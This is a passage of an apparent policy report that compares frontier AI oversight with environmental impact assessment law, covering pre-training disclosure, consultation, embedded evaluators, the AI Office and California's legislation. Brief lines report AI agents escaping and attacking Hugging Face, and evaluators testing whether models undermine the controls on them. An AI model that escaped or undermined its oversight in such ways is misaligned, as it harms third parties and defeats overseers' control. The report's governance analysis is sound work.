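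The public also had some warning before Astra's broad release in 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI said that it would soon release the model broadly, although the model had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Only trusted testers would initially have access to its strongest cyber capabilities. A hospital that read this could prepare its defences, but OpenAI was announcing a decision rather than inviting comments on a proposal.

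Outside testers and government institutes give their views before some releases. Their role resembles that of the specialist authorities, such as a nature agency or a water board, that must have a chance to comment in an EIA. A tester can find a fault that no member of the public would notice. But the company usually chooses its testers, and they may know no more than the company about what a hospital or a small bank could cope with.

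The general public has had more say on rules than on individual models. Around a thousand participants helped draft the Code. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about a thousand Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. In EIA terms, these were consultations on a plan, and a project under the plan would still need its own consultation.

*Going public* (Groves, Peppin et al., 2023) draws on interviews with nine people who worked at AI companies and three outside experts, conducted between September 2022 and January 2023. It found that companies used public participation piecemeal and gave participants no power over decisions. Participation was expensive, companies had no incentive to be open about it, and the lack of a clear context made it harder. The interviews predate the safety frameworks, but the problem of context remains, because a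 general-purpose model has no equivalent of the residents who live near a proposed project.

The advantage of an EIA is that the authority must take the public's comments into account and explain how it did so, although the public does not make the decision there either. The directive also partly addresses the problem of context. Environmental organisations that meet the requirements of national law automatically count as part of the "public concerned", even if none of their members lives near the project. A similar rule for AI would let a patients' association or a group of network engineers comment without first showing that a model would harm them in particular.

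### Sharing information before training

At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies committed to assess risks before and during training "as appropriate". They also promised to give trusted actors, such as their home governments, more detailed information that they could not publish. Belfield (2025) interprets these commitments in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* and lists eight kinds of information that a company could provide before a training run begins.

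| Information | What others could do with it | Possible reason to hold some back |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Testers can reserve staff, and schools and job centres can prepare | Rivals could change their own release plans |
| Expected computation | Governments can see whether the run will cross a legal threshold | It hints at costs and performance |
| Training data | Biological sequence data would point to possible biological abilities | Good data are a commercial advantage |
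| Expected capability | Governments can prepare if the model may approach a risk threshold | It reveals performance to rivals |
| Monitoring during training | Outsiders can judge whether the company would notice a surprise | It could expose weaknesses |
| The computing site, its owner and its power source | Authorities can help protect it, and anyone can estimate emissions | It could attract attacks |
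| Security measures | The government can see where the company needs help | Details could help thieves |
| Evaluators, their resources and their time | Outsiders can check later whether the tests took place | Little, since system cards usually name them anyway |

Belfield would give the public less detail than governments on some items. For example, a company might state publicly that its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and tell its home government its RAND security level and the details. He thinks the burden would be small because companies already have this information. Publishing it or giving it to governments should not raise competition concerns, unlike exchanging it privately with rivals.

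The items are more useful together because officials can check them against one another. Suppose the company with the invented model reports a planned run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a cluster that performs 2 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second. The run should take 3 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 35 days. If the company also says the run will last 105 days, the cluster could perform about 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, enough to cross the Californian threshold. The extra time may have an innocent explanation, such as an allowance for breakdowns, but officials would know to ask about it.

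The proposal would also tie a capability forecast to a particular training run, unlike the Code's general date estimates. Belfield accepts that such forecasts will sometimes be wrong, and so wants companies to describe how they will watch for surprises.

As a substitute for Espoo, however, the proposal has two gaps. The fuller information goes to trusted actors such as home governments, so Brazil might learn no more about an American training run than the public does. The proposal also gives nobody a right to reply to what companies disclose. A comment period could fit into the timetable. The company with the invented model notifies the Commission on 15 January and starts training in March. If it published a short report on the same day as its notice, a 30-day comment period would end on 14 February and leave about two weeks to consider the comments. That is a short time, but the company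 could still change a data filter or postpone the start.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

In the most recent case of a developer warning a government, Anthropic and OpenAI were each testing unreleased models when their researchers discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography, or mathematical methods for protecting data, that internet security depends on. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

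The public learnt from three US agencies on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use, though the agencies said these posed no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The National Security Agency (NSA) separately urged those responsible for the most sensitive US government networks to move faster to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

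According to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had heard about the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid. He declined to name the algorithms and said the NSA should answer questions about why the details were secret.

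| Espoo step | What happened in the cryptography case | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Early notice to affected states | The companies told the US government, which told Britain; the public notice followed on 2 December | Partial |
| Reply from the affected state | Britain commented publicly but referred some questions back to the NSA | Partial |
| Report sent to the affected state | Britain knew enough to call the discovery valid; the public statements named no algorithms or methods | Partial |
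| Comments from the public on equal terms | No invitation to comment in the public statements | None |
| Consultation | The companies consulted the US government about disclosure | Partial, since this was not between states |
| Decision taking account of the views | Disclosure followed consultation with one government | Partial |
| Reasons sent back | General reasons in public statements, such as giving defenders time | Partial |

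The comparison is a little unfair. The United States signed Espoo but never ratified it, and a discovery is not a proposed project, since the weaknesses had always been in the mathematics. Security researchers also commonly warn those who can repair a flaw before telling everyone else, because early publication would help attackers. Even so, the case shows that when AI developers find something that could affect many countries, which governments learn first can depend on where the companies are based and which allies their government trusts.

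The public notice was hard to act on for people who had no other information. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward the switch of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. Britain kept its target of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, though Whitehouse stressed that the date was not optional. Both timetables may be sensible, because the systems differ. But a bank in Nairobi deciding between 2027 and 2030 could not tell from the statements whether it used the affected algorithms, or how long attackers would need.

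The official account was also incomplete. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) summarised an Axios report on what the companies had said in private. The warning in that title is compatible with the public assurance that there was no immediate threat, but it would have given other governments a better idea of how soon they might need to act.

Partial information can also do harm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of seemingly mixed messages that left even cybersecurity experts unsure how serious the threat was. Two days before the agencies' warning, Anthropic had published a separate theoretical attack on the newer standards, and rumours were spreading of an AI breakthrough on a famous mathematical problem with implications for encryption. Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply. The coordinated statements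 on 5 December were an attempt to restore calm. According to the Finnish Environment Institute, one benefit of the Espoo procedure is that it provides information "before rumours develop".

The US government also appears to have done more than receive warnings. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compared its role in some ways to a secret regulatory regime, and Constantin reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. If so, one government can influence a release before it happens, which the AI Office's paperwork doesn't guarantee. But affected states and the public can't comment on a proposed release they don't know about.

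### The channel between the United States and China

In September 2026, after a summit with China, the United States announced a dialogue on AI between the two countries and a channel for AI incidents. The channel is closer to Espoo than the cryptography warnings were in one respect, because it connects governments that do not already trust each other.

The closest parallel to an incident channel in environmental law is the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which states agreed a few months after the Chernobyl disaster. It requires a state to report an accident that could send radiation across a border, so that others can protect themselves, whereas Espoo requires notice before anyone builds the reactor. An incident channel could have been useful in July 2026 if OpenAI's escaped agents had attacked a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, but it would not have given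 China a chance to comment on the tests beforehand.

The channel also leaves out every other country. A fault in an American model could do most of its damage in India, which would have to rely on its own contacts in Washington.

### When the harm could fall anywhere

The Espoo procedure depends on being able to identify which states a project may affect. Its definition of a transboundary impact covers effects within another state's area that are "not exclusively of a global nature". For example, soot from a coal-fired power station near a border falls on the neighbouring state, which can claim a place in the procedure, but the station's carbon dioxide warms the whole planet, so no state can claim to be specially affected by it.

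The word "exclusively" leaves some room for effects that are widespread but not wholly global. The Finnish Environment Institute's guidance treats long-range effects as covered by the Convention, including those from far-travelling pollutants and from activities that harm migrating animals. It advises looking for how an effect would travel and comparing the project's contribution with the background from other activities. A model that made it much easier to attack one widely used type of power-station controller would mainly threaten the countries using that controller. An assessor could list those countries, even if they were on several continents.

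A weakness in common cryptography is more like the carbon dioxide example, because almost every country relies on that cryptography, but exposure still varies. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70 per cent of British internet traffic. A country where it protected only 10 per cent would have more to lose from the same discovery and a stronger claim to an early warning.

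Espoo has another limit that is at least as important. It covers effects on the environment, including human health and safety, but it covers social or economic effects only where they result from changes to the environment. It would therefore cover an epidemic, but not the theft of money from bank accounts after someone broke their encryption, even if the theft crossed borders.

The high seas belong to no state, so the 2023 treaty on biodiversity there, which entered into force in January 2026, opens the assessment to all states, not only neighbouring ones. A state that controls a planned activity there publishes a notice through a central information system. All states and interested groups can comment when the state settles the scope of the assessment and again when it has a draft report. The state must consider substantive comments, respond to them and publish the result. If it decides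 that no assessment is necessary, it publishes that decision too, and other parties have 40 days to register their views. The state in charge still makes the final decision on the activity.

Much of this would suit AI. Under the treaty, anyone can comment without first proving that they are affected, but the states likely to be most affected still get particular attention. A notice about the hypothetical model could go to every government, with closer consultation for those that depend on the systems the model might attack.

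The other candidate is *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025), a resolution by the Institute of International Law, a private association of leading international lawyers. It would require an assessment whenever there are "plausible indications" that a planned activity may cause significant harm. If the assessment found a risk, the state would have to notify all other states, hold consultations and inform the public as far as possible. States would owe these duties to the international community as a whole, so any state could hold another responsible for breaking them.

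The resolution fits AI better than Espoo does in two respects. Its definition of risk includes a low probability of disastrous effects, which describes many of the scenarios in safety frameworks. Its duty to notify applies to existing activities as well as proposed ones, so a state would have to warn others if it found a serious danger in a model already in use.

Neither text applies to AI, though. The treaty concerns the ocean. The resolution covers the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace, and even there it does not bind states. AI doesn't fully fit either kind of rule, because an AI-assisted epidemic or cyberattack would do its harm inside countries, as under Espoo, but would potentially affect all of them, as harm to the high seas does.

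The high-seas treaty is the better model for a procedure, because it specifies who can comment and when. The resolution gives the better reason for having one, which is that a state owes the duty to all others. The main drawback of including everyone is that a notice to some 190 governments can't contain secrets, so it would have to be almost the same document that the public sees. The details would still be shared with smaller groups.

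### Secrecy and the exceptions in EIA law

AI developers have good reasons to keep parts of an assessment secret. A full account of how a model could help someone make a pathogen might itself help that person. Details of security are useful to thieves, as are details of training to rivals. The affected state may also be a rival, and might read the report mainly to catch up.

EIA law already makes allowance for most of this:

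- **Protected information.** Espoo leaves intact national rules that protect industrial and commercial secrets or national security. The European Union's directive has a similar rule, and when a report crosses a border, the limits of the state where the project is proposed apply.
- **Defence.** Member states may exempt projects whose sole purpose is defence, case by case, if an assessment would harm that purpose. A model on sale to schools and offices would not qualify merely because an army also used it.
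- **Exceptional cases.** A member state may exempt a specific project if the normal procedure would defeat its purpose. It must then consider another form of assessment, publish its reasons and inform the Commission, which passes the documents to the other member states. The duty to notify affected member states remains.

These exceptions are broad, and a determined government could use them to hide a good deal from its neighbours. But apart from the defence exemption, they mostly protect particular facts or change the form of the assessment. Fantasia might keep the barrage's control software secret, for example, but it would still have to tell Arcadia about the barrage and consult it about the rise in the river.

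Anthropic made a similar distinction in 2026. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, described in detail two attacks that its researchers had discovered using Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other improved an attack on a deliberately reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so publication carried little danger and let other cryptographers check the work. In December, when the weaknesses concerned cryptography in use, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods.

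That distinction is reasonable, and it still allows much to be made public. The December statements disclosed that a danger existed and which standards were safe, without explaining how to exploit it. A company could similarly publish a notice of a planned training run that gives the date, the expected computation and the areas of risk, and invites comments. It could share the threat scenarios only with the authorities.

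Who decides what stays secret matters as much as the rules on secrecy. In an EIA, national law sets the limits and the authority applies them. Under Senate Bill 53, the AI developer makes its own redactions, for reasons such as trade secrets and public safety. It must describe and justify them as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. In the cryptography case, the companies and one government decided between themselves what to keep secret. Both had sound security reasons for secrecy, but the companies also had customers to reassure, and the government may value weaknesses in other countries' encryption. Other states could not check which of these reasons had prevailed.

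### Rating for notification and consultation

| Question | Notification | Consultation |
|---|---|---|
| **Is the content there?** | Partly supplied: the Code requires notice to the Commission, but no AI document provides for notice to affected states elsewhere | Missing: companies hear from testers and officials, but no document gives affected people a chance to comment on a planned model and a right to an answer |
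| **Does it come before the decision?** | Partly supplied: the Commission can learn of a run before training, while most others hear at or shortly before release | Missing: no comment period has to precede training or release |
| **Who receives it?** | Partly supplied: the Commission and sometimes the US government receive early notice; other states depend on publication or on their allies | Partly supplied: selected testers and authorities can give their views, while the public and most other states cannot |

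## Independent review, reasons for the decision and legal challenge

Public comments matter in an EIA because the company that wants to build does not decide whether the project goes ahead. Under the European Union's directive, different bodies write the report, make the decision and review that decision. A company developing a frontier model does most of this itself.

### The division of roles

Suppose a company wants to build a paper mill with a capacity of 300 tonnes a day. It hires hydrologists and biologists to write the assessment report, because Article 5(3) of the European Union's directive requires competent experts. The county authority then examines the report. If nobody on its staff can judge a forecast of how the effluent will spread, it has to find someone who can. It must also ask the company for any missing information it needs, such as figures for a dry summer, when the river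 is low.

The authority then writes its reasoned conclusion and decides whether to grant development consent, which the directive defines as the decision that "entitles the developer to proceed". The company cannot build without this consent. If the procedure has taken several years, the authority must make sure its conclusion is still up to date before it grants consent.

Article 9a requires the authority to be objective and free of conflicts of interest. A city that builds its own tramway is both applicant and authority, so it must separate the two functions within its organisation. In *Seaport* (2011), a case about the strategic assessment of plans, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that one part of an authority may give an independent view on another part's plan if the reviewing part has real autonomy, including its own staff and resources.

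A river conservation group that thinks the authority ignored the dry summers can go to court under Article 11. It can challenge the procedure or the substance of the decision, and the cost must not be prohibitive. Individuals must show a sufficient interest or an impaired right, depending on the country, but environmental organisations that meet national requirements have standing automatically. In *Trianel* (2011), the Court of Justice allowed a German environmental group to challenge a coal-fired power station using rules that protect nature in general, although German law had let such groups rely only on rules that protect individuals.

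Article 10a requires penalties for breaches, which must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive".

| Role | Paper mill | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the report | The project developer's experts | The AI developer's staff |
| Examines it | A public authority | Internal reviewers and evaluators the company chooses; the AI Office receives the Model Report |
| Decides | The same authority | The company's leadership |
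| Hears challenges from the public | A court or similar independent body | Nobody, as far as the decision to release is concerned |
| Penalises breaches | National authorities or courts | The European Commission; California's attorney general, through the courts |

### Release decisions inside the companies

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Later versions also keep the decision inside the company but give the trust a larger role in checking it. Under version 3.2, from April 2026, the trust can request an external review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic selects the reviewers subject to the trust's approval. The trust also elects most of the directors, but none of these powers lets it veto a particular release.

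At OpenAI, the chief executive or their designee decides after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group. The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's board can overrule that decision. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California's attorney general confirms that the committee can halt a release. These powers make the committee the closest equivalent to a competent authority inside any of the three companies.

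The committee's independence is less certain. According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), an advocacy site, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the commercial company. Most directors who might have to stop a profitable release therefore also have duties to the company releasing it. A lawyer applying the *Seaport* test would also ask whether the committee has its own staff who can examine a safety case without relying on the people who wrote it.

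Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.0) leaves the decision to an internal governance body. If a model has reached a Critical Capability Level, the company can proceed to general release only after this body finds the company's safety case adequate.

All three companies publish some of their reasons in system cards or similar reports, and the Model Report gives the AI Office a fuller account. But these are the companies' own reasons, like those of an applicant in an environmental impact assessment. There, the authority must give separate reasons because an applicant can't be expected to argue against its own project. The authority's reasons can also show where it disagreed with the applicant's report. If a member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had opposed the release of Astra, OpenAI would not have had to disclose this in its public documents.

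### Outside evaluators

Companies gave some outsiders much more access in the autumn of 2026. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had argued that tests of the finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Anthropic's unfiltered contractor platforms were a procedural failure.

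The Code requires external evaluation before release unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to a reference model. A company can also release a model without external evaluation if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty. Under the chapter by Samwald and colleagues, evaluators control the publication of their findings.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) goes further for one organisation, METR. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in set categories, such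 as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. SecureBio and Accenture also evaluate Anthropic's models, with less access and narrower rights to publish.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors with narrower terms:

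- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses its right to explain the limits of its work publicly.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that it takes no payment and that OpenAI must approve its staff.
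- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and can set its own priorities within that run.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

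The table compares the terms.

| Evaluator | Access | Right to publish | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators under the Code | What they need to test the model's systemic risks | Yes, within confidentiality terms | None |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, offices and staff | Yes, with redactions in set categories | None |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training records and approved staff | Two reports, with redactions | None |
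| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models, including at least one that is only for internal use, and selected tests | Results for released models only, with redactions | None, but it can take concerns to the Safety and Security Committee |
| METR at OpenAI | Snapshots and monitoring records from one training run | Yes, with redactions and possible delays | None |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Findings as the work progresses | None |

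Google has taken part in a shorter exercise. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning text. METR used this access to assess the risk from misaligned agents working inside the companies.

### How far the evaluators are independent

The conditions at OpenAI drew immediate criticism. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages, which might show what worried staff. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards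 exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal, which is a safeguard because readers would at least know that something was missing. But an employee might still withhold an uncomfortable fact, knowing that Apollo would have to ask OpenAI about it.

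Under its terms, Transluce cannot publish results for models in internal use only, so the public can learn nothing from it about a model until OpenAI has released that model. This is a drawback for anyone who wants an assessment before the decision. The Safety and Security Committee does receive the unredacted findings and could act on them earlier.

Redactions can also remove most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covered how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not only the set categories it had announced three weeks earlier. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR listed the kinds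 of evidence it could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are, but they still have to take the conclusions largely on trust.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR should be trusted as a check on Anthropic. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that a financial auditor with such ties would probably have to withdraw. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given METR.

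METR's public criticism of Anthropic's reasoning answers part of this. The point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares METR's role with that of inspectors stationed in large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its inspectors. An evaluator that found a grave fault in a model could warn the company and publish what it was allowed to, but the company would still decide whether to release the model.

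### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office is the public body that most resembles a competent authority. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through the Office. The Office can demand documents and test a model itself or through independent experts. The Commission can require a company to reduce a systemic risk, restrict a model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

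These powers are considerable, but a model can go on sale without the AI Office's approval, whereas the mill cannot be built until the EIA authority approves it. A shortage of staff therefore delays projects that need an EIA, but lets models go on sale unexamined. The Model Report can also arrive after the release, when withdrawing the model would disrupt its users.

The powers were only four months old in December 2026, which is too short a time to judge how readily the Commission will use them.

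### California and the White House Accord

Under Senate Bill 53, California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to 1 million dollars for each violation. That maximum is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in 500 million dollars a year, the level at which the heaviest duties begin, and 0.002 per cent for one that takes in 50 billion. Penalties for several violations would add up, and a company would also dislike the publicity, but the penalty alone would hardly be dissuasive in the sense of Article 10a.

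*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the thinking behind the law. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, but gives public bodies the means to verify what the companies say. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published on 18 November, recommends that the state set minimum safety standards instead of leaving them to companies. Independent testing would be compulsory during training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

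These recommendations are not law, but the governor has signed two bills that could supply the examiners. Senate Bill 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and Assembly Bill 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

Testing during training would bring California closer to the timing of an EIA than the Code does. The verifier's approval would work much like development consent if a company whose model was found unsafe could not continue until it had fixed the problem. If the company only had to publish the finding, it would still decide for itself whether to continue. A shutdown order resembles the power to close a dangerous factory, and does not replace examining the plans before the factory is built.

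At the federal level, companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Anthropic says the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its four assessors as part of how it meets that pledge.

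Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to check against. A financial auditor, by contrast, checks accounts against established rules and can refuse to approve accounts that break them. Under a voluntary accord, a company would have no legal duty to act on its auditor's findings.

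### What an EIA lawyer could challenge

A hospital association might want to stop a new model because it believes attackers will use the model to exploit flaws in medical software before hospitals can install the fixes. It might also believe that the company's tests did not account for how long hospitals take to install them. If the project were a paper mill, the association's lawyer would wait for the authority's decision and ask a court to annul it.

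There is no such decision here. In the EU, the association could send its evidence to the AI Office, but the AI Act reserves the formal right to complain about a model's provider for companies that build on the model. If the Office did nothing, the association would struggle to bring a case, because the EU courts generally hear only applicants whom a measure concerns directly and individually. The AI developer could easily meet that test if the Commission fined it or recalled its model, so it would have better access to the courts than the hospitals.

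Only California's attorney general can enforce the penalties in Senate Bill 53. The National Environmental Policy Act would not help the association either, because no federal agency licenses the release. The association's members could sue for damages after an attack, but they would have to prove that the model had contributed to it, and their patients would already have been harmed.

Constantin reported that the US administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. If the report is right, the government sometimes does something like refusing consent. But it has published neither criteria nor reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether it stopped a model because of a danger to the public or because it wanted to keep a useful capability to itself. In an EIA, the duty to give reasons for a refusal also protects the applicant.

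### Reasons that a court could test

Courts seldom redo the scientific work in an EIA. They mainly check whether the authority considered what the law required and whether its reasons support its conclusion. METR's May review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report gives an idea of how such a check might work for AI.

Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative, and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

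METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Anthropic was therefore right about the risk, as far as METR could tell, but had not shown this when it released the model.

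A court hearing an EIA challenge could treat that as a serious defect. In *Altrip* (2013), a case about a flood-retention scheme on the Rhine, the EU's Court of Justice held that a national court may let a decision stand despite a flawed assessment if the decision would have been the same without the flaw. The court must not make the challenger prove otherwise. Anthropic might have passed that test, since the later evidence supported it, but it would still have had to defend its reasoning before a judge. That prospect gives an applicant a strong motive to get the survey right the first time.

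### Whether regulators know enough to decide

The usual argument against giving a public authority this role is that it would not understand what it was approving. Singer and colleagues point out that companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise. AI also changes so quickly that early rules may lock in methods that do not work. An official who cannot follow a safety case might approve everything or, fearing blame, block everything. The public could then have delays and a false sense of security.

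Article 5(3) of EIA law requires an authority that lacks expertise to find experts. A rural county with no dam engineers, for example, cannot approve a company's proposed dam unexamined on the ground that only the company understands dams. It hires consultants or asks a national agency.

Independent review could also work for AI, because people outside the developers have the expertise to do it. METR, an outside organisation, found the flaws in Anthropic's survey. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release, and the AI Act already lets the Commission appoint independent experts. Outside experts have mostly lacked access and authority, which a government could give them.

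Finding experts without conflicts of interest would be harder. The field is small and people change jobs often. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one contributor has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI and another contributor has gone to California's Office of Emergency Services. Such moves can spread useful knowledge, but an examiner who hopes to work for a company may hesitate to criticise it. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. A public authority would need rules at least as strict, and salaries high enough to keep its staff.

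Hiring experts also would not settle questions that nobody can yet answer. In its November assessment, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it as well. An authority with the best experts might have been no surer, but it could have asked for more evidence, attached conditions or refused consent until the evidence was clearer. The need for expertise is a much stronger reason to give an authority good staff and full access than to leave the decision with the company, which faces the same uncertainty and has a commercial interest in going ahead.

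### Rating for review, reasons and legal challenge

| Question | Decision and reasons | Independent review | Legal challenge and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Is the content there?** | Partly supplied: companies explain their decisions, but no public authority reaches its own reasoned conclusion | Partly supplied: evaluators examine selected risks on terms agreed with the company | Partly supplied: regulators can seek or impose penalties, but there is no consent for affected people to challenge |
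| **Does it come before the decision?** | Partly supplied: the company's reasons usually precede release but not training | Partly supplied: the Code requires external tests before release, with exceptions, while some reviews appear months afterwards | Missing: no court review is available before release, and penalties follow a breach |
| **Who receives it?** | Partly supplied: the AI Office receives the full reasons, and the public a selection | Partly supplied: the public receives redacted reports | Partly supplied: regulators and companies can use the legal procedures, while affected people mostly cannot |

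## Checking the comparison against other tests and the record of environmental assessment

EIA is only one possible standard for judging the AI documents. If a test with different criteria reveals the same gaps, they are probably real, but if only the EIA list reveals them, they may reflect a standard written for dams and roads. EIA's record also matters, because copying the procedure would be of little use if it rarely improves projects.

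### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, applied the most detailed alternative test. They work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, and they scored the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one as promised at the Seoul summit. Their 65 criteria adapt practices from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, and fall into four dimensions:

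- **Identification:** whether the company classifies known risks, looks for unknown ones and works out how each could lead to harm.
- **Analysis:** whether it defines how much risk it will accept and turns that into measurable thresholds.
- **Treatment:** whether it specifies safeguards in advance and checks that they keep working.
- **Governance:** who decides, who can object, who audits and what the company publishes.

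Each criterion is scored from 0 per cent, for no mention, to 100 per cent, for the highest possible standard. A firm promise scores higher than "we may consider". The criteria carry different weights, but the four dimensions count equally, so Anthropic's overall score of 34 per cent is the average of 26, 21, 41 and 49.

| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
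| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
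| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| **Median** | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| **Best practice combined** | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The bottom row is the score of an imaginary company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion. If one firm scored 90 on audits and 10 on security, and another the reverse, each would average 50, but a third that copied the stronger practice of each would reach 90. The imaginary company's score of 54 per cent is three times the median, so impossible commitments cannot explain all the low scores. Stelling and colleagues caution that 16 of the 65 best scores came from outside the five leading developers, and that a company with weaker models may find ambitious promises easier to publish.

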